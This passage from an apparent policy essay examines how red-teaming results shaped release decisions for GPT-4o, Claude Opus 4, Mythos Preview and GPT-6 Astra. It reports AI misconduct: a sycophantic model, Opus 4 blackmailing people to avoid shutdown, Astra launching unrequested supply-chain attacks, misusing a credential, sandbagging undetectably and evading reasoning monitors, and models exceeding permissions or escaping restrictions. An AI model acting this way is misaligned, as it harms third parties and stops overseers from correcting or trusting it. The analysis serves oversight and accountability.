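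The second argument is right that the knowledge was valuable, but it excuses too much. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack, so the test did not protect the public from that model. The company could also have learned most of the lesson in May, without harm to Hugging Face, if it had followed up on what its own staff saw. A well-contained test would have provided the warning with much less harm.

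Restricting only tests would not work either. The agents' unauthorised communication began in training, and a developer that ran fewer tests would still train its models and give them to employees, but would know less about how the models behave. It would make more sense to require a licence for running highly capable agents with access to tools, whether for training, testing or internal work. A hospital that asks a chatbot about doses should not need a licence.

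Small research groups might struggle to meet the conditions, and then only the developers could test the most dangerous models. An authority could reduce this problem by providing a secure facility for outside testers.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers and others who run AI models to secure the systems they control. The disagreement is therefore more about how strict precautions should be and who should enforce them than about whether they should be compulsory.

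Enforcement could also make developers more secretive. California's figure of more than 80 cases came from OpenAI, and a rival that expects a lawsuit may count its own incidents less carefully. Developers should therefore face a much higher penalty if they hide an incident than if they report it.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Speed matters when other developers use the same contractor or set of tasks, because investigators can warn them before their own tests go wrong.

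## What developers decided when the results were in

Even when an investigation is quick, the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. If red teaming governs deployment, we would expect developers to sometimes withhold, delay or restrict a system because of what testers found. Five decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between April 2025 and September 2026 provide a rough test of this.

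### GPT-4o and the testers who felt uneasy

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, the update had generally done well in automated tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

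OpenAI had good measurements of the update but also a vague unease about it, and launched it because the trial users liked it. Two days after the rollout finished, the company saw problems in the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The trial also relied partly on such ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

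Red teaming had little chance of catching the problem. OpenAI used it for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The people who noticed something were doing informal checks that the company calls "vibe checks".

OpenAI now considers the launch a mistake. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. The second promise is sensible but hard to apply, because experienced testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine. In its review, OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts about GPT-4o or how often similar doubts had proved right, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give the next warning.

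### Claude Opus 4 and a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's tests suggested that Opus 4 was better than its predecessors at guiding untrained people towards a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that Anthropic was not sure the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*).

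Anthropic's policy required ASL-3, the next of its AI Safety Levels, unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the resulting safeguards. Separate programs check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so an intruder would need longer to copy the parameters.

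The inconclusive results therefore changed how Anthropic released the model, but not whether it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had already started work on the safeguards, even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. That preparation probably made it much easier to be cautious when the results for Opus 4 came in.

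Other worrying results had less effect. Newman and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's own report, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic did not consider this a major new risk. The restrictions on what the model would help with covered only those four kinds of weapon, so they did not address the blackmail.

Critics also accused Anthropic of changing its rules. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that the policy of May 14, 2025 did not publicly define that level, although Anthropic said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if so, outsiders cannot check whether a model falls short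 of a level that nobody has publicly defined.

Anthropic reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 it weakened a different part of the policy by dropping its promise to pause.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a rival with similar scores

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the hacking ability found in testing, and gave access only to selected outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute.

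The Institute's tests show how much such a decision depends on the developer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the Institute's expert-level cyber tasks on average. GPT-5.5 later passed 71.4% and completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, but OpenAI still put it on sale.

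The scores do not prove that the two models were equally dangerous. The gap of 2.8 percentage points could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview may have been better at things the Institute did not measure. OpenAI may also have trusted its safeguards more, although the Institute found a universal jailbreak in them. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about models with similar results on the same test. Once customers could buy GPT-5.5, Anthropic's restraint probably protected the public less than it would have otherwise.

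Withholding a model from the public also does nothing to contain it during testing, as the breaches by Anthropic's own models showed.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 27 days before release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, Help Net Security reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to safer environments.

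By September 1, OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-defended web browser and run commands on the computer behind it. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found two more that were unknown.

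OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, two days after the Critical designation and 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first and that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers but planned to extend them to more people working on defence.

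The new safeguards might stop customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users could review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, would stop.

OpenAI argued that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of its published results support this. The figures below come from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from the UK AI Security Institute as reported by The Next Web.

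| Test result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted forbidden target during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Controlled its written reasoning when told to, at moderate length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
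| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The fifth row is bad news because OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that, when told to, it can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Transformer quotes the company as admitting that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already covertly underperforming on safety work it disliked.

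OpenAI was still confident about releasing Astra, mainly because the model had respected restrictions in its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But a model that can hide what it is doing might also behave well only during those tests. OpenAI has some evidence against this. Astra did not seem able to hide the reasoning it needed for difficult tasks, and in one sabotage test, a strict monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. These results are more reassuring about elaborate sabotage than about a simple decision to do a job badly.

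OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models are aligned. That promise is too vague for outsiders to know when OpenAI has broken it.

### What outsiders found after Astra's release

On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute published its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The Institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the product attacks anyone.

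On OpenAI's planted targets, Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none, but in the Institute's simulation Astra completed an attack more than four times as often as Sol. The second result counts against a general claim that Astra stays within its task better than Sol. Greater skill may explain part of that result, since a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. But the harm to someone whose software Astra tampered with is the same whether Astra's willingness or its skill increased.

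By then OpenAI had become more careful about its claims, adding to the system card on September 9 that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes a similar point more bluntly, asking developers to say "better on the evals" when that is what they mean.

OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitoring raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra took a login credential and used it to read private messages. Astra's rate of one flag in about 1,600 tasks is low, but it would mean roughly 630 flags in a million tasks.

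On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about a new use of Astra, always-on agents called "dots". Rare misbehaviour has more chances to occur in an agent that runs all the time than in a chatbot that stops after each answer, so the evidence for releasing the chatbot does not automatically justify releasing the agent.

The card also shows that a developer's decision can depend on where it sets its thresholds. Astra fell short of OpenAI's indicative thresholds for Critical biological ability on all four current tests. On one, which involved predicting whether coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise its methods and thresholds. This is a reasonable way to start, but the same score could have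 led to a different decision if the threshold had been lower.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a release that did not happen

Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions it had permission to take.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which test results stopped a public release, but it also has the least published evidence. Only a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that one reason for releasing Astra was that it stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 may have been worse than Astra at this, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after a model got round the company's network restrictions on September 20. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to tell these explanations apart.

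Shelving the public release also leaves open whether employees can use the model. Under OpenAI's November rules, a model like GPT-6.1 could pass the review before internal use but fail the one before release.

### Which part of the decision the results changed

| Model | Whether | When | To whom | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No, but OpenAI withdrew it within days | No | No | No |
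| Claude Opus 4 | No | No known delay | No | Stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | Not known | Selected outsiders only | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Some weeks of delay | Few people got the strongest cyber functions | Stronger refusals and more monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release in October | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Test results clearly influenced four of the five decisions. They had the most effect where someone had decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic and OpenAI had written thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and even an inconclusive result triggered precautions. OpenAI had no such rule for a chatbot that felt slightly off, and it gave more weight to the good measurements.

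Findings about ability seem to have mattered more than attacks on the safeguards. The deciding factor was what the model could do for Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra, and what it did without permission for GPT-6.1. Testers keep finding jailbreaks, but none of the published accounts describes one that stopped a release. Developers appear to restrict access when a model has dangerous abilities, and to treat jailbreaks as faults to repair.

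### Commercial pressure

A developer that restricts one function can still sell the rest. Astra's ordinary functions were due to reach paying customers within days, while the restricted ones mainly interested specialists. Delaying the whole model would have cost far more than restricting those functions. If commercial pressure influenced the decisions, we would expect roughly the pattern in the table, where results changed the conditions of release more readily than they delayed or stopped it. But we would see the same pattern if the restrictions were sufficient, so the table alone does not prove that commercial pressure influenced the decisions.

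There are more direct signs of hurry. Days before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, one of its employees boasted on X that the company had never updated that line of models so quickly. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at the company, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true of tests that software can run, but the warning about GPT-4o came from people who had spent time talking to the model.

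OpenAI has also reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which dealt with the most severe risks. A company can move such work to other teams without doing less of it. The change would matter more if the testers now answered to managers responsible for launching products, because they might then hesitate to report a result that would delay a launch.

OpenAI delayed training runs and pays for a great deal of extra monitoring. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone. Developers can evidently resist commercial pressure, at least when the danger is dramatic and easy to explain.

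### Decisions the public does not see

The five cases are not a fair sample of release decisions. Suppose developers make 100 such decisions and test results change 10 of them. Because caution makes a good story, the developers publish detailed accounts of 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the other 90. Testing then changed 40% of the decisions the public reads about, but only 10% of all the decisions.

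The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a developer that quietly drops a bad model before announcing it may never mention the tests that led to that decision. Some of the most effective testing may therefore never become public. The news about GPT-6.1 reached the public through a newspaper.

Developers also supply most of the information about these cases and choose what to include. In its unusually frank review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, without naming who was responsible. The published accounts of Astra do not make clear what the company's safety advisers recommended or whether its leaders followed the advice. OpenAI looks worse than a developer that made the same mistake and published nothing, so judging companies only by the failures they admit will discourage them from admitting any.

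Government reviews have not filled the gap. CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had asked the White House to publish the framework it uses to review new models such as Astra.

### What a fair record would contain

Developers already publish a good deal about their procedures. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, explains how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. To judge whether a company follows its procedures, outsiders would also need an entry for each decision, with at least the following:

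- the version tested, the planned release date and the results that would delay or stop it, all written down before testing
- every test the developer ran, including abandoned ones, with the number of trials and the previous model's results
- the advisers' recommendation, any dissent, and the name of whoever made the decision, with the reasons
- the changes the developer made because of the results
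- incidents, corrections and withdrawals after release

The first item would stop a developer from choosing its standard after seeing the score. The last would show how good the developer's judgement had been and preserve corrections that customers might miss. For example, a hospital that read the card on September 3 would have seen incorrect scores for Astra on HealthBench, a set of medical tests. OpenAI revised the scores on September 22 because it had set up the original tests incorrectly.

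In such a record, the GPT-4o entry would show how many testers had doubts and what they wrote. The Astra entry would include how much harder to monitor the model would have had to become for OpenAI to refuse to release it.

Some entries would contain dangerous details or trade secrets. A regulator could hold the complete version and publish a shorter one, with the rest due by a set date unless there is still a good reason for secrecy. Employees might also write blander objections if they expected the public to read them, so the published version could name only the person who made the decision.

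Medical researchers had a similar problem with drug trials that went unpublished when the results were disappointing. Registering trials before they start makes the missing ones easier to spot. Developers could open an entry when they begin testing a model, before anyone knows whether it will be released. If they opened entries only for released models, the record would omit the cases where testing led them not to release a model, which are the cases where testing had the greatest effect.
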